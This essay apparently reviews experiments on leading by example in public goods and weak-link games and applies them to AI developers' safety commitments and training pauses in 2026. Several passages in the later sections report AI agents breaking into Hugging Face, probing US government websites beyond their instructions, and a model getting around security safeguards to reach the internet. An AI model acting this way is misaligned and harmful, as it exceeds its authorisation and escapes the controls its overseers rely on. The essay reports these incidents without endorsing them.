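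### Speeches, and who gets the blame

A leader can also just ask for high effort. In *The Illusion of Leadership* (Weber, Camerer and colleagues, 2001), groups played two or three rounds, and then a randomly chosen member gave a speech urging everybody to choose the efficient number. Cartwright and colleagues, who describe the speech as a prepared statement, report that it worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten.

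Small groups almost always reach the efficient outcome without a speech, so the speech deserves little credit for the pairs' success. The failure in large groups is more informative. Telling people that they would all gain by choosing 7 doesn't help much if they already knew that but doubted that the others would choose it.

Participants thought the leaders of small groups had led well and the leaders of large groups badly, although the leaders were chosen at random and the real difference was group size. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain an outcome by someone's character when the situation caused it. In a second experiment, members of large groups voted to replace their leader more often, even though doing so cost them a little money.

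### Managers of groups stuck at low effort

Free-form messages can do much better than a set speech. In Brandts and Cooper (2005), in *It’s What You Say Not What You Pay*, each "firm" had four employees and a manager, who did not work but profited from the employees' effort. Employees chose 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of effort and earned

200 − 5 × (own effort) + B × (lowest effort in the firm),

where B is a bonus rate. For the first ten rounds B was 6, a much harsher game than the one at Kent. Working 40 hours could raise an employee's earnings from 200 to 240 if everybody else did the same, but lowered them to 0 if anybody chose 0. By round 10, the lowest effort was 0 in 77 of 86 firms.

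In most firms, a participant then took over as manager for up to 20 rounds and could raise the bonus to as much as 15. Some managers could also write to their employees, and in some firms the employees could write back, though not to each other.

| | Bonus only | Manager writes | Manager and employees write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 28 | 27 | 21 |
| Average bonus rate | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
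| Average lowest effort | 4.2 | 12.7 | 20.1 |
| Lowest effort, Cleveland firms | 5.1 | 15.4 | 28.0 |
| Lowest effort, Barcelona firms | 3.5 | 4.9 | 16.9 |
| Manager's profit | 183 | 376 | 446 |

Bonuses were similar in all three treatments, so the differences in effort must come mainly from the messages. The table lists the two cities separately because most firms in which only the manager could write were in Cleveland, and most firms with two-way messages were in Barcelona. In Barcelona, messages from the manager alone hardly helped. Brandts and Cooper trace this to what the managers wrote. Managers in Barcelona were more negative and drew attention to the bonus less often.

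The messages that worked best were simple. They asked everyone for a particular high effort, explained that all would gain, and suggested that the employees were well paid. Profits were about 33 percent higher in rounds when the manager asked for more effort, and likewise when the manager mentioned the bonus. Raising the bonus by one unit left profits almost unchanged, because the extra pay used up the extra revenue. Managers chose their own words, so the higher profits that went with good messages may be partly due to better managers. Brandts and Cooper adjusted for each firm's performance in the previous two rounds, which only partly removes this problem.

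The bonus had little effect. To justify raising effort, an employee needs to be 94 percent confident in each colleague when B is 6 and 71 percent confident when B is 14, assuming each colleague will either match the increase or stay at 0. Even 71 percent is a lot to ask in a firm where the lowest effort has been 0 for ten rounds. Increases in the bonus had more effect than its level did, which suggests that employees partly took an increase as a signal to try again. When employees wrote back, their most useful messages advised the manager on what to say to the others.

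### One follower who doesn't follow

These managers couldn't set an example because they did no work. In *Communication, leadership and coordination failure*, Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2017) used the harsh payoffs from the first ten rounds of that experiment. In some groups, one of the four players led by choosing first, while in others the leader only suggested an effort level. Some of the 63 groups had a leader from the start, and others first played ten rounds without one.

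Of the 35 groups that began without a leader, three had a lowest effort above 0 in the tenth round. Among groups with a leader from the start, 5 of 14 were above 0 in that round when the leader chose first, and 4 of 14 when the leader made suggestions. Leaders who arrived after ten bad rounds raised effort briefly, but every group whose lowest effort was 0 when the leader arrived was back at 0 ten rounds later.

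To find out why, Dong and colleagues asked followers to state their response to every possible choice by the leader. Many followers matched the leader, but a sizable minority chose 0 whatever the leader chose. On average, a follower's effort rose by 0.58 for each unit of the leader's in the first round with a leader and by 0.39 in later rounds. Matching at those rates would be respectable in a public goods game, but in this game a single follower choosing 0 canceled the others' effort. Followers who saw others choose 0 also became more likely to do so themselves.

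Dong and colleagues mostly blamed followers, while Cartwright and colleagues had blamed leaders. Both may be right about the games they studied. In the first round with a leader, the leader could have raised the lowest effort in 22 of 58 groups by choosing differently. But given how followers responded overall, 0 was the most profitable choice for the leader and the best choice for each follower.

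In the Kent game, a leader who moves from 1 to 7 breaks even if the lowest follower moves at least half as far, a matching rate of one half. The public goods game with four players and q = 0.4 has the same break-even rate, but its followers only need to reach it on average. In the Kent game, even the least responsive follower has to reach it.

The table compares the two games, assuming that each follower either matches the leader fully or doesn't respond. The public goods game has endowments of 25 tokens. The last row adds six more followers and keeps the same payoff rules.

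| | Public goods game | Weak-link game at Kent | Weak-link game of Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader sets no example and earns | 25 | 0.70 | 200 |
| All three followers match: leader earns | 40 | 1.30 | 240 |
| Two of the three match: leader earns | 30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Chance of matching, per follower, at which the leader breaks even | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| The same with nine followers | 17% | 93% | 98% |

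If one of the three other players doesn't follow, the leader in the public goods game is still better off than if nobody had given. In either weak-link game, the leader and the two players who followed would have done much better if the leader had set no example. A larger group makes leading more attractive in the public goods game but riskier in the weak-link game, where a single low contribution sets the result for everyone.

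Followers also hold back for different reasons in the two games. In the public goods game they profit from holding back, but in the Kent game a follower who lets the others down earns 0.70 instead of 1.30. Such a follower probably expects somebody else to fail and wants to be safe. Punishing these followers may therefore matter less than convincing them that everybody else will follow.

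## What the experiments show together and why they differ

Some experiments with the standard public goods game found that a leader raised average giving considerably, and others found no effect. Most had only 10 to 20 groups per treatment, so much of this variation could be chance. Two meta-analyses give a more reliable estimate.

### The pooled results

Eisenkopf and Kölpin asked other researchers for data on the individual decisions in their experiments. They looked only for experiments that picked leaders at random and kept the same people in each group throughout. Twenty studies qualified, and usable data were available for 14. Eleven of these, with 369 groups in total, also had a control condition without a leader.

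In those 11 studies, members gave an average of 38 percent of their endowment without a leader and 51 percent with one. After adjusting for differences such as group size and q, Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate the gain at 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Across all 14 studies, leaders gave 60 percent and followers 48 percent. In a group of four, the leader's larger contribution therefore accounts for about two fifths of the gain.

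The gain in average giving doesn't depend on any single study, but three other results do:

- Giving fell more slowly with a leader, by about 0.7 points a round instead of 1.2. This difference is no longer significant without a large Hamburg experiment by Eisenkopf and Walter.
- Members of the same group gave more similar amounts when they had a leader. This also fails without the Hamburg experiment, and in the simplest of three models it fails without the experiment by Güth and colleagues.
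- Followers gave more in larger groups. In the model that leaves out the leader's contribution, this is no longer significant without one American experiment with groups of six.

Eisenkopf wrote or co-wrote three of the 11 studies. Those three supplied 164 of the 369 groups and include the two largest gains. Without them, the gap in average giving shrinks from 13 points to about 7. The data also seem to include 14 control groups twice, because Rivas and Sutter reused the control from Güth and colleagues.

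Groups with a fixed leader gave 13 to 17 points more than groups whose leader changed. The gap is probably partly due to other differences between the experiments, since Güth and colleagues compared fixed and rotating leaders directly and found no significant difference.

*Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), the second meta-analysis, also found that leaders raise giving significantly and that frequent changes of leader weaken the effect. Followers gave about 79 percent as much as their leader, and only a small share of group members were willing to lead. Leaders earned less than followers but were usually no worse off than the average member of a leaderless group.

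### What one more token earns the leader

The 79 percent is a ratio of two averages, while the matching rate is a slope. A follower who always gives 8 tokens gives 80 percent as much as a leader who gives 10, but has a matching rate of zero.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate the slope at 0.68 to 0.71. In their simplest model, a follower with 20 tokens gives about 1.8 tokens plus 0.68 for each token the leader gives. This follower gives 5.2 tokens when the leader gives 5, and 11.9 when the leader gives 15. The follower's contribution falls from 103 to 79 percent of the leader's, but the slope is the same.

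A leader who is thinking of giving more needs to know the slope. With four players, q = 0.4 and a matching rate of 0.7, an extra token returns

0.4 × (1 + 3 × 0.7) = 1.24 tokens.

If this is right, leaders would make money by giving more. But the slope may overstate how much followers respond to the leader, because leaders in fixed groups also react to their followers. In the public bad experiment, where leaders followed secret instructions and couldn't react to their followers, the slope was only 0.42.

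The treatment averages provide another check. Leaders gave about 22 points more than members of leaderless groups, and followers gave about 10 points more. If we treat the followers' increase as their response to the leader, the matching rate is about 0.46, and the leader gets back only 0.95 tokens for each extra token contributed. This fits Eichenseer's finding that leading usually costs little compared with having no leader.

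This check may be too pessimistic because it assumes that a leader who gives only an average amount has no effect on followers. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's simplest model, followers of such a leader give slightly less than members of leaderless groups. The true rate is probably between 0.46 and 0.7, so an extra token roughly pays for itself or earns a modest profit.

### Why some experiments find no effect

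The table shows the 11 studies with a leaderless control, one of which used two group sizes. All contributions are percentages of the endowment.

| Experiment | Players | Member of a leaderless group gives | Leader gives | Each follower gives | Change in group average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konstanz | 3 | 30 | 67 | 57 | +31 |
| Hamburg, Eisenkopf and Walter | 3 | 24 | 53 | 49 | +26 |
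| Norway, public bad game with instructed leaders | 5 | 14 | 85 | 25 | +23 |
| Magdeburg | 4 | 35 | 61 | 49 | +17 |
| Hamburg, small groups | 3 | 38 | 55 | 51 | +14 |
| Jena, fixed leaders | 4 | 40 | 61 | 50 | +12 |
| Munich, unequal returns | 4 | 36 | 50 | 41 | +7 |
| Virginia and Texas | 6 | 68 | 86 | 71 | +5 |
| Erfurt | 4 | 51 | 54 | 46 | −3 |
| Hamburg, large groups | 6 | 77 | 85 | 70 | −5 |
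| Jena, imposed sequence of leaders | 4 | 40 | 47 | 31 | −5 |
| Aachen | 4 | 56 | 56 | 46 | −8 |

Leaders gave at least 14 points more than members of leaderless groups in the eight comparisons where average giving rose, but at most 8 points more in the four where it didn't. Many of the null results therefore probably occurred because the leaders hardly set an example. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, since the leader's contribution counts toward the group average, and an unusually generous control group makes both the leader's contribution and the group average look smaller by comparison. But followers also gave more than members of leaderless groups in all eight comparisons where average giving rose, and less in the other four.

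Chance matters too. Five experiments, one each in Magdeburg, Erfurt and Aachen and two in Jena, used groups of four and q = 0.4, but their results range from −8 to +17 points. Their margins of error are 16 to 21 points, so the true effect could be the same in all five. The average is about +3, with a margin of error of about 9.

Some differences in design probably matter too. Potters and colleagues found no gain from having a leader under full information, but they also paired players at random. The groups in the table had full information too, but they stayed together, and most gave more with a leader. So the random pairing may matter more than the full information.

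With a low return, leaders need a higher matching rate to break even. Followers seem to care about the return too. In the pooled data, when the leader's contribution was the same, they gave 5 to 8 points more for each 0.1 increase in the return, q.

The evidence on group size is harder to interpret. Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates imply that a leader adds about 17 points in a group of three, 11 in a group of four and almost nothing in a group of six. But the groups of six already gave 68 to 77 percent without a leader, so a leader could add little. All the groups of three with a comparable control came from Eisenkopf's studies, so group size may not explain the difference.

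Leaders chosen at random include free riders, who may set a poor example. But imposed leadership can't fully explain the null results, because the pooled gain comes entirely from imposed leaders.

The next table brings together the conditions that strengthened or weakened the effect in particular experiments.

| Condition | Effect of moving first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader knows the project's value | Stronger | Total giving rose by about 50 percent when followers could see the leader's choice (Potters and colleagues) |
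| Leader can exclude a follower | Stronger | Members gave 20.8 tokens, against 10.0 without a leader (Rivas and Sutter) |
| Leader volunteers | Mixed | Giving was much higher than with imposed leaders in Jena, but followers gave about the same in Lyon |
| Leader receives pay | Mixed | Moderate pay raised giving, but higher pay was harmful (Cappelen and colleagues) |
| Leader has higher status | Stronger | Giving was 80 percent higher than when the lower-status player led (Kumru and Vesterlund) |
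| Everyone shares a group identity | Stronger | Giving rose by more than 30 percent (Drouvelis and Nosenzo) |
| Followers don't know how unequal the endowments are | Weaker | The leader had almost no effect (Levati and colleagues) |
| Later contributions are worth less | Reversed | Total giving fell from 14.3 to 10.2 tokens when the player who valued the project more went first (Gächter and colleagues) |
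| The lowest contribution decides | Weaker | Groups stuck at zero effort were back at zero ten rounds after a leader arrived (Dong and colleagues) |

### Participants and stakes

Ten of the 14 studies in Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data took place in Germany, and the others in Italy, England, Norway and the United States. Participants in leadership experiments are mostly students, who play in groups of three to six for about an hour. They divide small amounts of money that the experimenters have just given them. People who have to give up their own savings or part of their firm's profits may set weaker examples and follow less readily.

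*Can Leading by Example Alone Improve Cooperation?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the evidence to China. The participants were also students and earned only about 12 yuan on average for half an hour. More than 60 percent of the gain in average giving came from the leaders themselves. Followers gave only 1.5 tokens more than members of leaderless groups, and the difference was not significant.

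*Motivate the crowd or crowd them out?* (Bartels and Kesternich, 2026) reports a field experiment with a broader sample, in which nearly 500 residents of Mannheim, Germany, could donate any part of a €15 survey payment to plant trees. Some residents read that the city was already spending about €3 per resident on the project, and others read that earlier participants had given about €3 on average. Reading about the city's spending had no significant effect on donations. Reading about earlier participants' donations increased the share of people who donated, and residents in this group gave about €1.40 more on average than those who read about the city.

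A city spends taxpayers' money, so residents may not have seen its spending as a sacrifice, or may have felt they had already paid. The control group also decided two weeks before the others, so the comparison between the two messages is more reliable than the comparisons with the control.

### When the group must agree on a project

Most of these games have only one project to support. In *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams?*, Corazzini, Cotton and Longo (2025) gave groups of four a choice of 12 projects. A project paid out only if it received at least 132 of the group's 220 tokens. One member had 76 tokens and a favorite project. The other three had 48 each and either all preferred the same alternative or liked three alternatives equally.

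The experiment had 360 participants in Venice, with 15 groups in each treatment. The table shows how often groups funded a project.

| | All choose at once | Richest member goes first | Richest member goes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others like three projects equally | 48% | 76% | 63% |
| Others prefer the same project | 59% | 71% | 79% |

When the other group members had no single favorite project, a visible first contribution showed them where to put their tokens. The richest member earned 28 percent more by going first than when everyone chose at once, so there was no leader's curse in that sense. Groups funded the richest member's favorite project in 60 percent of rounds, up from 34 percent. When the others already agreed on a project, going first had no significant effect. The richest member then seemed more useful contributing last, when they could make up any shortfall.

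Following is also less of a sacrifice in this game than in the standard one. A token in a funded project earns its giver half as much as a token kept, but a follower whose tokens are needed to reach the threshold gains by giving them, so even selfish followers may respond to the leader.

### Language models as players

Experiments with language models don't yet show whether models give more or less when they can see what a first mover gave. In *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), models worked on tasks in sequence and saw what earlier models had done. But the study also changed the payoffs to make contributing worthwhile for each model, and it had no treatment in which the models couldn't see each other's work.

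Language models are also unreliable substitutes for human followers. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that 8 of 11 models gave amounts close to people's in the first round of a public goods game, but none did in the last. Seven models gave more at the end than at the start and one gave less, whereas giving in human groups usually declines.

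## Anthropic's "race to the top": what it did first and who followed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried for years to lead its rivals by example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated the strategy on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He defines the race to the top as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" while using "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along. He expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and to match its practices because good engineers want to work where those practices exist.

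Amodei's account of this pressure is mostly about hiring. Many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

This could work even on a rival that cared only about profit, whereas a selfish follower in the standard public goods game has no reason to copy anyone. But the evidence is one executive's recollection, which names no practice or company, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but warns that candidates may cite X to fit in at Anthropic, giving rivals an exaggerated idea of how much X matters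 to recruits.

What rivals did, and when, is better evidence. The record is clearest for safety frameworks, outside evaluators and delays in training.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards or halts follow if it finds them. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, before any other major developer had such a policy. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards for the next level weren't ready.

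OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its *Preparedness Framework* three months later. Under it, OpenAI rated the risk of its models from low to critical in areas such as cybersecurity, and promised not to develop a model further while its rating stayed at critical. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a *Frontier Safety Framework* that it called exploratory. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. In February 2025, Meta published its framework and xAI published a draft.

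The order of events and the close resemblance between the early frameworks fit the race to the top, but the developers were also responding to some of the same people. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had been promoting such policies and advised Anthropic on its framework. In the autumn of 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, and OpenAI announced in October that it was writing one. Anthropic may have shown its rivals what a framework could look like, but OpenAI would probably have published something anyway. Meta and xAI published theirs only after promising governments that they would. Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to have a framework, so having one is no longer evidence of Anthropic's influence.

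The developers also added escape clauses to their frameworks, so one developer's weak safeguards could give all the others a reason to weaken theirs. In October 2024 Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's restraint would then make little difference to the total risk. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge any such change publicly.

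In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold.

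Less than six months later, OpenAI had to act on the kind of commitment Anthropic had withdrawn. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the *Preparedness Framework* had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point. OpenAI, the follower, therefore kept to the practice after Anthropic, the first mover, had given it up. That may not last, because OpenAI was already preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

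### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The pledge wasn't conditional on what other developers did, but Amodei called on governments to require the same of them.

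Anthropic announced the start on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators*. In mid-November OpenAI announced its own arrangement, which has different terms, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| How much access | Employee-like for METR, less for other evaluators | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
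| Control over what evaluators publish | No veto over METR's reports, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI brought in more organizations, while Anthropic seems to have given METR broader access. How much either arrangement reveals will depend on how the companies use their right to redact. For example, in METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

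The case for Anthropic's influence is stronger here than for the safety frameworks. Giving outsiders this kind of access was unusual, and OpenAI did it two months after Anthropic's pledge, with one of the same evaluators. But OpenAI had its own reasons to need outsiders to vouch for it, whatever its rivals did. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated the attack and published its findings in August, before Anthropic's pledge. In September Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education website.

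Amodei notes that the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* had also advocated similar steps across the industry. In his November essay, he still asks for a law requiring every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, so he doesn't seem to expect Anthropic's example to be enough.

### Slowing down training

OpenAI, not Anthropic, was the first of the two to hold back training in 2026.

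| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; 1,386 employees of AI companies ask for tools to slow the frontier |
| August 7 | OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that doesn't meet stricter security requirements |
| August 18 | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in training |
| September 9–11 | OpenAI's leaders talk of slowing down |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for the whole industry to slow down |
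| September 25–26 | OpenAI pauses the training of its latest models |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks; OpenAI's leaders publish an essay on limits |

The August pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety concerns, according to Fortune. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, reports that it covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, on models meant for deployment. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the new safeguards to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's own framework required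 it to slow work on Astra.

OpenAI's second halt came within hours of another disclosure, that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to pause again. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) instead attributes the September delay to an internal model that got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

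Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment (getting it to behave as people intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

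If one company followed the other here, Anthropic followed OpenAI, though it may have learned more from OpenAI's accident than from its pause. Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack and the fact that AI has begun to speed up its own development. He argued that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. Anthropic's delay still added something new, since OpenAI had stopped only after incidents and a worrying test result.

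OpenAI's leaders had also begun to talk about slowing down before Amodei did. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought developers might need to slow down as monitoring became less reliable, according to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026). On the same day, September 9, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described similar appeals from the company. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

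Both companies may have been responding to their own employees. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement, warned that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the whole field. OpenAI was using the word "pacing" by August, and Amodei used the statement's title for both essays. Employees who want a slower pace could press every developer at once, without Anthropic having to go first.

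Politicians were also putting pressure on AI developers. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on a congressional website, describes security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. But President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." Anthropic's delay came after the November elections, when calls for new restrictions were growing. The company may have wanted to influence the coming laws or prepare for them.

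### Who has responded so far

Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September call to slow down the same day his essay appeared. Microsoft's chief executive also agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had come out against slowing down two days earlier. A company gives up very little by publicly agreeing that everybody should slow down, so these replies are weak evidence that rivals will follow.

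On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should become relative to humans, and called for safety standards that all developers would share. The two companies now ask for similar things, but OpenAI's essay came out so soon after Amodei's that OpenAI was probably preparing it before Anthropic's announcement.

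Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers do not appear to have announced matching delays in the first days of December. This is only weak evidence that they won't follow, since a company could hardly reconsider a large training run in five days.

### How much time the delay buys

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, losing six weeks would halve its lead. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

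The effect on safety looks much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic has postponed one training run while the rest of its research continues. By January its researchers may have better methods to use in that run, which would make up for some of the lost time. For the same reason, Anthropic probably gives up less than six weeks of its lead.

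The same essay also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and it could matter more than the first measure. Lifland expects the wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

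Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures would add nearly that much time.

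*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström had taken Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, but after reading the 14-day offer, changed the 50 to 85. Häggström thinks the driver should stop the car.

Investors don't seem to have seen the new measures as a great sacrifice either. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei's announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if a company gains from showing restraint, it has less need for rivals to do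 the same.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could also check whether the pause was real, and Amodei describes them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

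### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic sets two examples. It shows rivals how to be more careful, but it also gives them a reason to go faster by building some of the most capable models in the world. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks the "top" of Anthropic's race is still far too low. If the safest practices in the industry are inadequate, AI will still be dangerous when every developer copies them, and faster development will bring that danger sooner.

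Amodei concedes much of the first point, writing that the race to the top works better for the company in front, but that being in front also accelerates the field. Amodei still argues that Anthropic's record supports the strategy as a whole, and that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice, but adds that at other times it doesn't. Amodei also admits that the strategy works to some extent from behind, and Mowshowitz uses this to argue that Anthropic doesn't need to be in the lead.

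A commenter on StanislavKrym's post offers a fuller defense of staying in the race. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone is then a bad bet, because if Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, competing raises the overall chance from 60 to 70 percent. But this assumes that Anthropic's competing doesn't speed up the race, which Mowshowitz disputes. If it makes everybody hurry enough to lower both chances by 10 points, the gain disappears. Nobody has measured either effect, so the numbers only illustrate the disagreement.

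On the second point, Lifland's view is close to Mowshowitz's. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects that making them so small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants developers to pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would have to wait for the benefits.

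Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everybody to slow down. A slowdown could protect a leader's position. But Amodei's proposals would also bind Anthropic and let the government block its models, so they don't rely on trust alone.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company." *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, a report by The Next Web, lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers. They accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organizers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause.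 They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

In explaining its February decision, Anthropic offered one reply, arguing that stopping alone would leave the frontier to less careful developers. Amodei offered another in an essay twelve days after the statement, where he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. But that leaves the decision to the company's own judgment, whereas the 2023 policy tied a pause to test results and safeguards described in advance. A rival could have copied the 2023 promise by writing the same rule into its own policy, as OpenAI largely did.

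## How far the experiments apply to rival AI developers

In the public goods game, a follower who contributes nothing does not take money from the leader. AI developers compete for the same customers, investors and staff, so one that slows down may lose them to rivals that don't. This affects how closely followers must match a leader for leading to be worthwhile.

### When followers can overtake the leader

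Suppose the leader loses an amount r to each rival for every unit that the rival fails to match. If the leader gives one unit more and each of the N − 1 rivals adds s units, each rival falls short by 1 − s. The leader then at least breaks even if

q(1 + s(N − 1)) − 1 − r(1 − s)(N − 1) ≥ 0.

With three rivals, q = 0.4 and a matching rate of 0.7, about the pooled laboratory estimate, the leader gains 0.24 per unit it contributes, before any losses to rivals. The rivals together fall 0.9 units short of fully matching each unit, so the leader comes out ahead only if r, its loss per unit of shortfall, is below about 0.27. At a matching rate of 0.5, the leader breaks even before those losses, so any loss to rivals leaves it worse off for leading.

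| Loss to each rival per unmatched unit (r) | Matching rate needed with three rivals | Matching rate needed with nine rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 63% |
| 1 | 86% | 76% |

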